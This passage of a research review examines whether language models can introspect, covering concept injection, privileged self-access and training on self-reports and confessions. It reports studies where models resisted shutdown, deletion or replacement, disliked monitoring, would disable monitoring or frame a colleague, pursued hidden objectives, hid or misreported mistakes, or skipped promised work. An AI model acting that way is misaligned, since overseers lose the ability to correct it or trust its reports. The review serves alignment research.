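A counterfactual is valid if it changes the model's prediction, but a valid counterfactual may reveal little about the model's threshold. Suppose a model predicts a high risk of heart disease for a patient with a blood pressure of 135, and 110 would have been low enough to change its prediction. The answer "80" is then valid but far lower than necessary. Researchers tested seven models on small tables of data, where they could obtain a model's prediction for every possible record and find the smallest edit that changed it. When asked simply for a counterfactual, the models almost always gave a valid one but often changed far more than necessary. When asked for the smallest change, they usually changed too little to affect the prediction. Their reasoning showed no attempts to predict their own behaviour, and prompting them to try had a negligible effect.

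The sorter could make both mistakes. It might say "I would have passed it if it had been a birthday card," which is probably valid but almost useless, or "I would have passed it without the exclamation mark," which is precise but may well be false.

### Whether an explanation helps someone predict the model

Chen and colleagues (2023) proposed a more practical standard, counterfactual simulatability. As Dehghanighobadi and colleagues describe it, a good explanation should let a reader predict how the model will handle different but related inputs. The tester can measure the benefit by giving the same cases to readers with and without the explanation:

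benefit = P(correct prediction | explanation) − P(correct prediction | no explanation)

The readers can be people or other models. In the sorter's case, they would see one of its verdicts and predict which of 20 edited messages it would flag. "I assumed a threat" might lead them to expect false alarms on every message that sounds urgent. If the sorter actually flags links, they would be wrong about calm messages with links and urgent ones without them, so the report could make their predictions worse. "I flag any message with a link" would be less flattering but more useful. A vague report may have no measurable benefit even if it is true.

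### Training models to predict the effect of an edit

Hint tests cover only causes that a researcher has thought of. In 2026, researchers built an automated pipeline, CHIVE, to discover causes instead. It runs a model 10 to 30 times on each of thousands of real user prompts, while an agent based on Claude Opus looks for surprising behaviour. The agent then edits the prompt repeatedly until it isolates the cause, and a separate judge checks its explanation against the results. In one investigation, a Gemma model kept misreading the range of a simple function. The function's misleading parameter names were the cause, since renaming them from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" almost eliminated the error.

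The researchers used these investigations to train models on two tasks. In counterfactual prediction, the model received a behaviour and a specific edit to the prompt, and predicted whether the edit would change the behaviour. In open-ended explanation, it proposed the causes of the behaviour and the experiments that would support them.

Training on counterfactual prediction improved both tested models, Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B, in every setting. The models also became better at predicting whether removing a hint would change their answers, although the training data had not targeted hints. On investigations they had not seen, they roughly matched Claude Opus 4.8 when it read the same transcripts.

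Open-ended explanation improved much less. On the hint questions, the researchers checked whether models named the hint more often when it had really changed the answer. The only notable gain was in the larger model, whose score rose from 0.59 to 0.68. Effects on simulatability were mixed: the explanations improved the predictions of two weaker readers, Gemma 3 12B and 27B, but worsened those of two stronger ones, Qwen 3.6 27B and Claude Opus 4.8. The stronger readers can probably infer a good deal from the transcript alone, so a plausible but wrong explanation misleads them.

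These results favour asking the sorter narrow questions such as "Would you have flagged this message without the link?", which are closer to what the models learned to answer than "Why did you flag it?" But narrow questions are of limited use, because an operator who can specify the edit can run the sorter on the edited message and get the true answer. The open question is more valuable because it might reveal a cause nobody had thought to test, but training improved the answers to it least.

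### Whether a model knows more about itself than an outsider does

A model could predict its own behaviour accurately without any special view of itself, by learning what models like it tend to do. Researchers therefore test for privileged access, information a model has about itself that another model could not learn from the same data about its behaviour. They train model A and model B on the same records of A's behaviour and compare their predictions:

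self-advantage = accuracy of A predicting A − accuracy of B predicting A

They then swap the roles, because A might simply be the better predictor of everything.

Binder and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, found a self-advantage for simple facts about short answers, such as the second character of a model's reply to a prompt or whether the model would choose the option that makes more money. They also trained GPT-4o to predict itself, then changed its behaviour with more training. The changed model predicted its new behaviour better than its old behaviour, though the researchers had not trained it on the new answers to the prediction questions. According to *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection*, a post about the work, models struggled to predict long outputs such as stories. Agents may have the same difficulty predicting their own runs of tool calls.

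Explanations of causes have given conflicting results.

| Researchers | What the model predicted | Self-advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues | Simple properties of its short answers | Yes |
| Binder and colleagues | Whether a hint would influence its answer | No |
| Li and colleagues | Whether a hint influenced its answer | Yes |
| CHIVE researchers | Whether an edit would change its behaviour | No |

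The CHIVE researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on each other's behaviour as well as their own. Llama predicted Qwen as well as Qwen predicted itself, and vice versa. Li and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one that studied benevolence bias, used the same pair of models and did find an advantage for models explaining themselves. The CHIVE researchers don't know why the results differ. One possibility is the amount of training data. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) describes Li and colleagues' finding as one about data efficiency, because models needed fewer examples to learn to explain themselves than to explain another model. With enough examples, a model trained to explain another might therefore catch up. The CHIVE result also doesn't rule out that the models had useful internal information that this training failed to draw out.

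Even a clear self-advantage may not show that a model knows what causes its behaviour. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that model B may predict model A poorly because B's training gave it different habits. In the paper's experiments, models judged sentences, for example as grammatical or not, and their judgements matched their own probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities. A model could also predict its behaviour by starting to produce the answer internally and reporting the result. This might let the sorter predict its next verdict, but would not tell it why it reaches that verdict.

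In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues propose a stricter standard, under which a model introspects only if its method is more reliable than any method a third party could use with the same or less computation. They asked models to report their temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a program picks tokens. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), models asked for a "crazy" sentence generally reported a high temperature whatever the real setting was. Another model that read the same prompt and sentence could infer the temperature equally well.

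The evidence that models know their learned tendencies is stronger. Plunkett and colleagues (2025) trained models to make choices using randomly generated weights for different features, so the models could not infer the weights from a general theory of how people or assistants choose. The models reported the weights fairly accurately. They may have been recalling stored facts about themselves rather than observing a decision as it happened, but a report such as "I tend to assume threats" could still be true if it came from a stored fact.

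The operator can easily make a similar comparison for the sorter by giving its log of messages and verdicts to a different model and asking what bias the log shows. If that model predicts the sorter's verdicts as well as the sorter does, the operator has no reason to give the sorter's self-report extra weight for being in the first person. The other model may even be the better choice, because models tend to be lenient toward actions in their own turns.

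### Concept injection

All of these tests infer what happens inside a model from its behaviour. In 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic began to change the inside directly, a method that Ben Brubaker, in Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026), compares to neurosurgery. The technique is a form of steering. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, proceeded in four steps:

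1. Record the model's activations just before it answers "Tell me about" followed by a word, such as "dust", and subtract the average for other words. The difference is a vector v that represents the concept.
2. Tell the model that a researcher can inject thoughts into its network and will do so on some trials.
3. Ask whether it detects an injected thought, and meanwhile add the vector to the activations h at one layer, so that h becomes h + αv, where α is the strength.
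4. Count a success only if the model coherently reports an injection, identifies the concept, and reports the injection before it mentions the concept.

The last condition matters because a model that had already written about dust could infer the injection by reading its own words.

At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. It never reported an injection in 100 trials without one, so its false alarm rate is probably below about 3%. In one failed trial, with "ocean" injected, it denied detecting anything but added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed." To check whether the vectors merely pushed the model toward "yes", Lindsey injected them during unrelated yes-or-no questions and found no increase in "yes" answers.

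The results depended heavily on the prompt. When Lindsey asked "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" without explaining the experiment, 2 of 50 responses suggested that the model had recognised the injected concept. An operator who asks the sorter why it raised a false alarm also doesn't tell it what might have happened inside it.

Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to that question, because it concerned a past action. Lindsey put an out-of-place word, "bread", in the model's turn and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually said the word was an accident. When Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into its activations from before the word appeared, the model said it had meant the word. Its account of its intention therefore depended on its earlier internal state as well as the visible text. But a report can depend on an internal state and still be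 false, as this one was, because Lindsey had supplied both the word and the apparent intention.

### What a detected injection shows

Lindsey's definition of introspective awareness has four requirements. A model's description of its internal state must be accurate, it must depend causally on that state, the influence must not pass through the model's own output, and the model must represent the state as its own. Lindsey gives only indirect evidence for the fourth requirement, and most of the later dispute is about it.

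Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that the models may detect only that something is unusual. If every trial is either normal or injected, "my activations were altered" and "this is strange" are true in exactly the same trials. They added trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept but did not alter its activations. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B had reproduced Lindsey's basic pattern of few false alarms and a fair number of detections, but both also reported injections in many of these added trials.

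In that version, the models had no option for a manipulated prompt, so "injection" was perhaps the closest available answer. Singh and colleagues therefore added the option. Llama performed near chance and chose "injection" too often, while Qwen strongly preferred to report no intervention. The researchers could not test the Claude models because injection requires access to a model's activations. The confusion between causes makes a detection weak evidence of introspection. It doesn't prove that these models lack introspection, though, because, as the researchers accept, a system could monitor its own states without knowing where they came from.

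They raised a simpler objection to studies in which models learn to predict labels derived from their own activations. In one such study, the labels described how strongly a model held to a known fact, such as Paris being the capital of France, when the prompt claimed it was Rome. Simple classifiers given only the initial representations of two of the names, without the prompt or the rest of the network, matched or beat the models. For Llama 3 70B, the classifiers scored 0.50 and the model 0.46 on one set of labels. The comparison somewhat favored the classifiers, which could learn from hundreds of examples, while the models saw 30. But it shows that the models could have succeeded without using information about their own states.

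Whether models can identify an injected concept is also uncertain. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) found that open-weight models often detected an injection without being able to name the concept, and tended to guess common, concrete words such as "apple". *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. After the model read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6%. Its answers about which of nine concepts had been injected were informative but far from reliable. They carried 1.05 bits of information, compared with 3.17 bits for perfect identification if the concepts were equally common.

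Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) examined how demanding the task is in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*. They altered the activations for one of nine sentences and asked OLMo 3 32B, a model whose training stages are public, which sentence it was. They also trained a probe to identify the sentence from the activations at the point where the model answers. Early in training, the probe was right 98.3% of the time and the model 11.1%, which is chance. By the end of the base model's training, the figures were 99.1% and 89.6%. Even with random weights, before any training, the probe was right 37.2% of the time.

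An injection leaves a trace that a very simple method can detect, so a model may not need a broader view of its own computation to report the location. However, the probe learned from hundreds of labelled trials, and its success doesn't show that the model uses the same information. The model's score was also fragile, falling to 37.7% when the researchers made the change at layer 6 instead of layer 0. An injection at layer 0 is close to altering the words themselves.

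Evidence about mechanisms partly answers the objection that detection is trivial. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar and colleagues (2026) found that detection relied on computation spread across many directions in the network and could not be reduced to a single linear confound. Suppressing the model's tendency to refuse improved detection by about 50%, which suggests that models can detect more than ordinary prompts reveal. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) removed internal components and measured how often models still correctly located an injection. For the concepts the models handled best, removing the ten most important components cut the rate from 84% to 14% in Gemma 3 12B, but only from 69% to 55% in Llama 3.1 8B.

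Macar and colleagues, who published before Singh and colleagues' critique, also describe the mechanism as anomaly detection. Singh and colleagues cite their work as a first step toward showing that a model represents its states through a process researchers can separate from its ordinary processing. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* proposes a different criterion, that a model's decision and its report about the decision should share computational structure. Meeting this criterion would be stronger evidence that a report is about the decision than merely sounding right.

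*LLM Introspection* (Shiller, 2026), dated 4 December, reviews a year of this research, reproducing the experiments on a wide range of models and testing explanations that don't involve introspection. What models have learned to say about AI leads them to deny having mental states, which affects how often they answer correctly. Shiller calls the results "fairly messy" and concludes that such factors can account for much of the apparent introspection in open-weight models. In Shiller's view, researchers with access to the leading companies' models must now show that those models are different. Readers who think training is likely to produce introspection may not accept that the burden of proof falls on those who claim it.

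### What injection could reveal about the sorter

Even reliably detecting injected concepts would not show that the sorter can diagnose its bias. An injected concept is a sudden disturbance, but a tendency to assume threats would be present whenever the sorter judges a message, so a mechanism that detects anomalies would have nothing unusual to detect.

A tester with access to the weights could test this more directly by injecting a "threat" vector while the sorter reads one harmless message. The tester would then remove the vector and ask the sorter to explain its verdict on that message and on an earlier, unaltered one. If the sorter writes "I assumed a threat" only about the message it read during the injection, the report depends on the state it describes. If it gives that reason for both, the injection has probably only made threats a more likely topic. An unrelated vector, such as "ocean",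 would serve as a control.

The tester should also vary the examples in the prompt while keeping the injection the same. In *Self-Reports Do Not Identify Self-Models*, Konrad found that three open models' reports about emotion-like states moved toward the answers in misleading examples, even though the intervention inside the model stayed the same. The sorter's context is full of such examples. By the time it explains itself, it has read the operator's correction, so "I assumed a threat" may echo the correction.

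## Training on self-reports and watching for changes in behaviour

Finetuning the sorter on its own confessions could change its verdicts even in sessions without a confession. The training examples would teach it to write confessions, not to judge messages, so the developer has to test whether its verdicts change.

Some researchers train a model to behave in a certain way and check whether its description of itself changes to match, which tests whether self-reports can be faithful. Others train the description and check whether the behaviour changes. Both experiments can produce a model whose self-description matches its behaviour, but only the second tests whether self-reports change behaviour.

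### Training the behaviour and reading the report

Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Tell Me About Yourself*, finetuned models on examples of risky choices that did not describe the choices as risky. The models then described themselves as risk-seeking. This shows that a model can describe a tendency it has picked up from examples, and "I tend to assume threats" could be true of the sorter for the same reason. The experiment does not show that the description had any effect, because the description was the outcome and the training had changed the choices directly.

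Some learned behaviours are harder to bring out. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, that makes a finetuned model describe what it has learned. The adapter detected all seven implanted behaviours they studied, such as giving false answers only under a narrow condition. An earlier adapter missed some of them and consistently reported wrong behaviours in their place, which is a good reason to test any method of training models to describe themselves on deliberately implanted behaviours first.

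### Explanations that follow changing behaviour

A developer who wants to train a model to explain itself has to take the explanations from some version of that model. The training then changes the model, and the explanations may go out of date. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, studied what happens in this situation:

1. They gave Qwen3-8B questions with and without a cue. In one task, the cue was a hint such as "Hint: A" in a multiple-choice question.
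2. From each pair of answers, they constructed an explanation stating whether the answer would change without the cue, and to what.
3. They finetuned the model on these explanations, with a penalty for changing its answers.
4. They tested the finetuned model on new questions and compared its explanations with its current behaviour and with the original model's behaviour.

The quantity that the training minimises is:

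loss = −log p(explanation) + λ × KL(original answers ‖ current answers)

KL measures how far the model's answer probabilities have moved from the original ones, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The researchers compared λ = 1 with λ = 0, which removes the penalty. The table shows the results for the hint task.

| | With the penalty | Without the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Both answers the same as the original model's | about 86% | about 54% |
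| Behaviour that the explanations fit better | The finetuned model's | The original model's |
| Correlation between effects on answers and on explanations | 0.89 | 0.53 |

With the penalty, the explanations correctly described the finetuned model in 88% of cases and the original in 78.5%, even though every explanation used in training described the original. Where the two models behaved differently, the explanation matched the finetuned model 79% of the time. This figure was 82% for moral judgements of Reddit posts and 63% for refusing requests.

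For the last row of the table, the researchers copied activations from one question to another. With the penalty, copies that shifted the answer usually shifted the explanation in the same direction, which suggests that the two rely on some of the same internal computation.

To test whether the finetuned model's behaviour had simply become easier to explain, Guo and colleagues trained a fresh copy of Qwen on that model's behaviour and explanations. The copy explained the finetuned model's behaviour correctly in 78.5% of cases, well below the finetuned model's own 88%.

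The researchers think the effect requires the explanations to agree with the model's behaviour often enough during training. When they kept regenerating the explanations and made a fixed share of them wrong, the effect appeared if at least 70% were right but not at 60%. Yet explanations from a Llama model also worked, although they agreed with Qwen's in only 53% of cases. The wrong explanations were random in one experiment and systematic in the other, which may account for the difference. Varying the learning rate also produced evidence against the hypothesis, so the conditions for the effect remain unclear.

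The most demanding test added a behaviour that the explanation training had never covered. The researchers trained a model to give particular answers to nonsense questions while they trained it to explain its answers to ordinary ones. It then correctly explained its behaviour in 90.5% of cases on the nonsense questions, and in 79.8% on nonsense questions it had not seen. A model without the nonsense training explained this behaviour only at chance level. A developer who retrains the sorter for another purpose might therefore get up-to-date answers to questions like "Would you have flagged this without the link?" However, Guo and colleagues trained and tested each model on a single type of cue.

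In the condition without the penalty, the researchers trained only the model's explanations, but its answers also drifted far from the original ones, almost entirely on questions that included the hint. Training a model to describe its behaviour can therefore change that behaviour as a side effect, and the change may not be an improvement.

### Training a self-description

*When AI Says It Feels* (Ishikawa, Ikeda and Ohba, 2026) summarises a 2026 study in which Chua and colleagues finetuned models to claim to be conscious. The models then expressed attitudes that did not appear in the training text, including sadness about shutdown, a dislike of having their reasoning monitored, and a wish for lasting memory. The effects were largest in GPT-4.1 and smaller in two open-weight models.

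These outcomes were mostly further statements rather than actions. A model can say shutdown makes it sad without trying to prevent it, and Chua and colleagues reported that their models stayed "cooperative and helpful" on practical tasks. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) compared models' ratings of themselves with their responses to realistic situations, and for several traits, higher ratings generally went with less of the behaviour.

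*The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* went further by measuring choices in scenarios. The models that rejected proposals to delete their parameters were among 25 made by training five open-weight models separately on each of five accounts of what "I" refers to, with 1,200 short dialogues per account. Models trained to identify with their model family rejected a plan to end that family 27 points more often than untrained models, but they rejected the other four kinds of change 17 to 35 points less often, so a general increase in self-protection can't explain the results.

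The choices also followed the details of each account, as the table shows.

| What the model learned that it is | Accepts replacement by an identical copy | Accepts replacement by an unrelated model | Approves an unneeded copy of itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 47% | 58% | 15% |
| Its parameters | 74% | 18% | 53% |
| Its preferences | 84% | 13% | 45% |
| Its current running process | 11% | 5% | 24% |

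An identical copy preserves the parameters and preferences but not the running process, so the models' answers roughly match what the training statements imply. The models chose between labelled options in hypothetical situations, with no tools and no way to copy or protect anything. The rates for deletion and replacement exclude responses that reached no decision. Untrained gpt-oss-120b reached a decision about deleting its parameters in only 9 of 64 responses, so its starting rate is very uncertain. The overall pattern doesn't depend on that model, since 72 of 75 comparisons across the five models moved in the predicted direction.

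Ishikawa, Ikeda and Ohba used reinforcement learning to train five small models to answer questions such as "Do you fear death?" in a more human-like way. For comparison, they trained other copies to be less human-like by reversing the sign of the reward. They repeated each kind of training with five random seeds and tested both sets of models on standard benchmarks. The more human-like models were less sycophantic, and less biased when the context settled the answer, but they were also less truthful. The benchmarks measured answers to test questions and did not involve actions with tools.

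The reversed training controls for the general damage from extra finetuning, if both versions cause about the same amount. But it makes it hard to tell which version caused a difference in scores. If the original model scored 60, the human-like one 58 and the reversed one 52 (invented numbers), the comparison would show a six-point advantage for human-like training, even though that training had lowered the score.

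### When self-reports carry misalignment

Finetuning a model on bad examples from one narrow area can make it behave badly in unrelated areas, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) produced this effect in GPT-4.1 by training the model to express unpopular tastes in art. They then finetuned a fresh GPT-4.1 on that model's statements about itself.

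The fresh model became slightly more misaligned overall than the model that had written the statements. The increase came from scenarios that tested whether it would disable monitoring or frame a human colleague. The model had no tools in these scenarios, so the result shows a willingness to do harm rather than harmful acts. Training on self-reports from the ordinary GPT-4.1 did not have a similar effect, so training on self-reports in general was not the cause.

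This comparison still can't show that the content of the reports mattered. Tagade and colleagues point to subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through text that appears unrelated to the trait. A further control would train GPT-4.1 on the misaligned model's answers to neutral questions, such as sums. If those answers made GPT-4.1 just as misaligned, the effect would depend on which model wrote the text rather than on the text being a self-report.

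Training on self-reports could also reduce misalignment. When the researchers mixed self-reports into the training data on unpopular tastes, GPT-4.1 became less misaligned than when they mixed in ordinary instructions. They made this comparison on one model and one set of harmful data. Mixing in self-reports worked less well on another set, insecure code, which had mostly not changed how the model described its identity.

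### Training a model to confess

OpenAI's work on confessions is closer to the sorter's case, because the reports are about misbehaviour. According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), Joglekar and colleagues (2025) trained models to write a separate confession after their main answer. They rewarded the confession's honesty independently of the task, and the confessions missed few cases of misbehaviour.

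This result concerns disclosure. To learn whether conduct changed, a tester needs a second rate:

disclosure rate = P(confesses | misbehaved)

misbehaviour rate = P(misbehaved)

Suppose the sorter skips a promised lookup in 20 of every 100 cases. It reports 4 of these skips before training and 18 afterwards. The disclosure rate has risen from 20% to 90%, but the sorter skips just as many lookups. An operator who counted only reported skips might conclude that it was skipping lookups more often.

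Separating the rewards makes sense if the aim is disclosure. If confessing reduced the reward for the task, the model could learn to hide its mistakes. But the separation also means that admitting a mistake gives the model no direct incentive to avoid the next one. Training on confessions could still change the model's behaviour as a side effect, because the same weights produce both its confessions and its work.

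*Spilling the Beans* (2025) used a related method. Researchers trained GPT-4.1 to make occasional factual mistakes, so that it would have real ones to admit, and to admit them when asked. In later tests, they gave the model a hidden objective to pursue without being caught. When questioned, it tended to confess the details. The habit of admitting mistakes had spread to a new situation, but this result is again about disclosure.

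*Split Personality Training* puts the honest reporter in an adapter that stays off while the main model works, so training the reporter can't change the main model's behaviour. This suits an auditor who wants to inspect an agent without altering it, but an operator who hopes better confessions will lead to fewer false alarms needs a different method.

### Training on reflections and measuring actions

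Two methods published in 2026 come closer to what that operator wants. In both, researchers trained a model only on its reflections and then measured behaviour they had not trained.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes counterfactual reflection training, which Anthropic tried on Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers started the model on 10,000 tasks, stopped it at random points and asked it to reflect, for example with "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" While it wrote each reflection, its context included twenty principles from Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave. The researchers then removed the principles and finetuned the model on the reflections alone.

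Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that the model behaved dishonestly less often in later tests without interruptions, so its conduct had changed, not only what it disclosed. Internal patterns linked to words such as "honest" and "integrity" had become active during the tasks, and removing them largely reversed the improvement. This is evidence that the training worked through representations the model also uses when it reports. But the reflections were mostly about which principles applied, and Anthropic had supplied those principles, so the result doesn't show that a model can improve by training on its own diagnosis of a fault.

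The method can also overcorrect. Other researchers adapted it to a Qwen3-8B model that had learned to praise users' answers to arithmetic problems. After the reflections, the model agreed with 2% of wrong answers, down from 52%. But it also disputed 54% of correct answers, compared with 13% for a model without any of this training. The experiment covered one model, one random seed and one kind of problem. The sorter could overcorrect too if reflections about assuming threats taught it to doubt every alarm, including justified ones.

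The clearest evidence about actions with tools comes from Light, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL*. A small model, Qwen3.5-4B, attempted to fix problems in real software, saw the available feedback and wrote a retrospection on its attempt. The researchers trained it to predict only the words of the retrospection:

loss = −(1/T) × Σ log p_θ(yⱼ | h, earlier words of y)

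Here h is the record of the attempt, y is the retrospection and T is the number of tokens in all the retrospections. The actions in h are part of the context, but the model isn't trained to repeat them. The updated model then made new attempts, wrote new retrospections and was trained on those. Its context never included an old retrospection when it attempted a task.

The table shows the share of problems the model solved in two sets of software tasks it had not trained on. An update is one adjustment of the model's weights.

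| Training | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.2% | 23.9% |
| Retrospections, 20 updates | 49.2% | 26.8% or 29.0% |
| Reinforcement learning, 40 updates | 48.0% | 25.3% |

The paper's abstract gives a lower figure for the SWE-bench Pro result than its main text does. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, so the difference between two single runs has a margin of error of about 6 points, or less if the runs are compared task by task. The five-point gain is therefore suggestive, and the 1.2-point lead over reinforcement learning could easily be chance. Tests of the submitted code determined whether each attempt succeeded, so the gain can't come from the model merely sounding more reflective.

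The subject of the model's retrospections also affected its later actions. In another version, the researchers asked the model after successful attempts how it could have solved the problem more directly. After training, it took 13.1% fewer turns than the model trained with the standard prompt, although nothing in the training penalised length. The researchers trained both models on retrospections, so that alone can't explain the difference.

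The retrospections did not have to explain the model's own reasoning correctly, and Light and colleagues warn against treating them as faithful accounts of it. Many also contained technical facts, such as which function had failed to clear some data, that could help with later tasks without telling the model anything about itself. In a small follow-up, giving extra weight to evidence or specific corrections led to more solved problems than giving it to general lessons. The differences from equal weighting were under four points, within the likely margin of error, but they fit the earlier finding that a correct value helped agents more than an admission of error. "I tend to assume threats" contains neither evidence nor a correction, so it may be a poor sentence to train on.

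### Controls for training the sorter

A developer could test whether training on self-reports would help the sorter by finetuning separate copies on different texts. Each copy would need the same number of examples, varied in wording but similar in length.

| Training text | What it tests |
|---|---|
| "I tend to assume threats." | The effect of the diagnosis |
| "I look up the sender before I judge a message." | The effect of the described practice |
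| "Mara, who sorts mail at another firm, looks up the sender before she judges a message." | Whether the text has to be about the sorter |
| "I cut each summary to two lines before I file it." | The effect of training on any self-description |

One copy of the model should be trained on the diagnosis and another on the practice, because the two could have opposite effects. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, training on a self-description moved choices in the direction it implied. If the same holds for habits, a sorter trained on "I tend to assume threats" might assume more of them, which would make the description more accurate but cause harm.

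The text about Mara is the control for self-reference. If it reduces false alarms as much as the sentence about looking up senders, the sorter has learned a procedure, and describing that procedure as the sorter's own added nothing. The operator might be satisfied with that, but could get the same effect by training on a manual. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* used its five accounts of the self as controls for one another, which shows that the content of a self-description matters, but not whether the description has to be about the model.

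The tests should use new kinds of messages, because a sorter trained on confessions about payment reminders may have learned only about payment reminders. They should also leave every self-description out of the instructions, memory files and earlier conversation. Otherwise the developer couldn't tell whether the sorter's behaviour came from the training or from text in its context.

Even then, the sorter may write the description itself. The models in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* reasoned before each choice, so they could have restated what they had learned about themselves and then chosen accordingly. Light and colleagues found that one update on retrospections changed the model's predictions for its reasoning about 3.5 times as much as its predictions for tool calls, which would fit a similar process. To check, the developer can require a verdict without prior reasoning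 in some runs and delete any self-description from the reasoning in others. If the improvement disappears, the training worked by getting the sorter to describe itself before it chose.

The developer should then count the lookups in the tool log and the verdicts on harmless and hostile messages, and record confessions separately. The developer should also repeat each kind of training several times with different random seeds, since it's impossible to tell from one finetuned copy how much results vary between copies.
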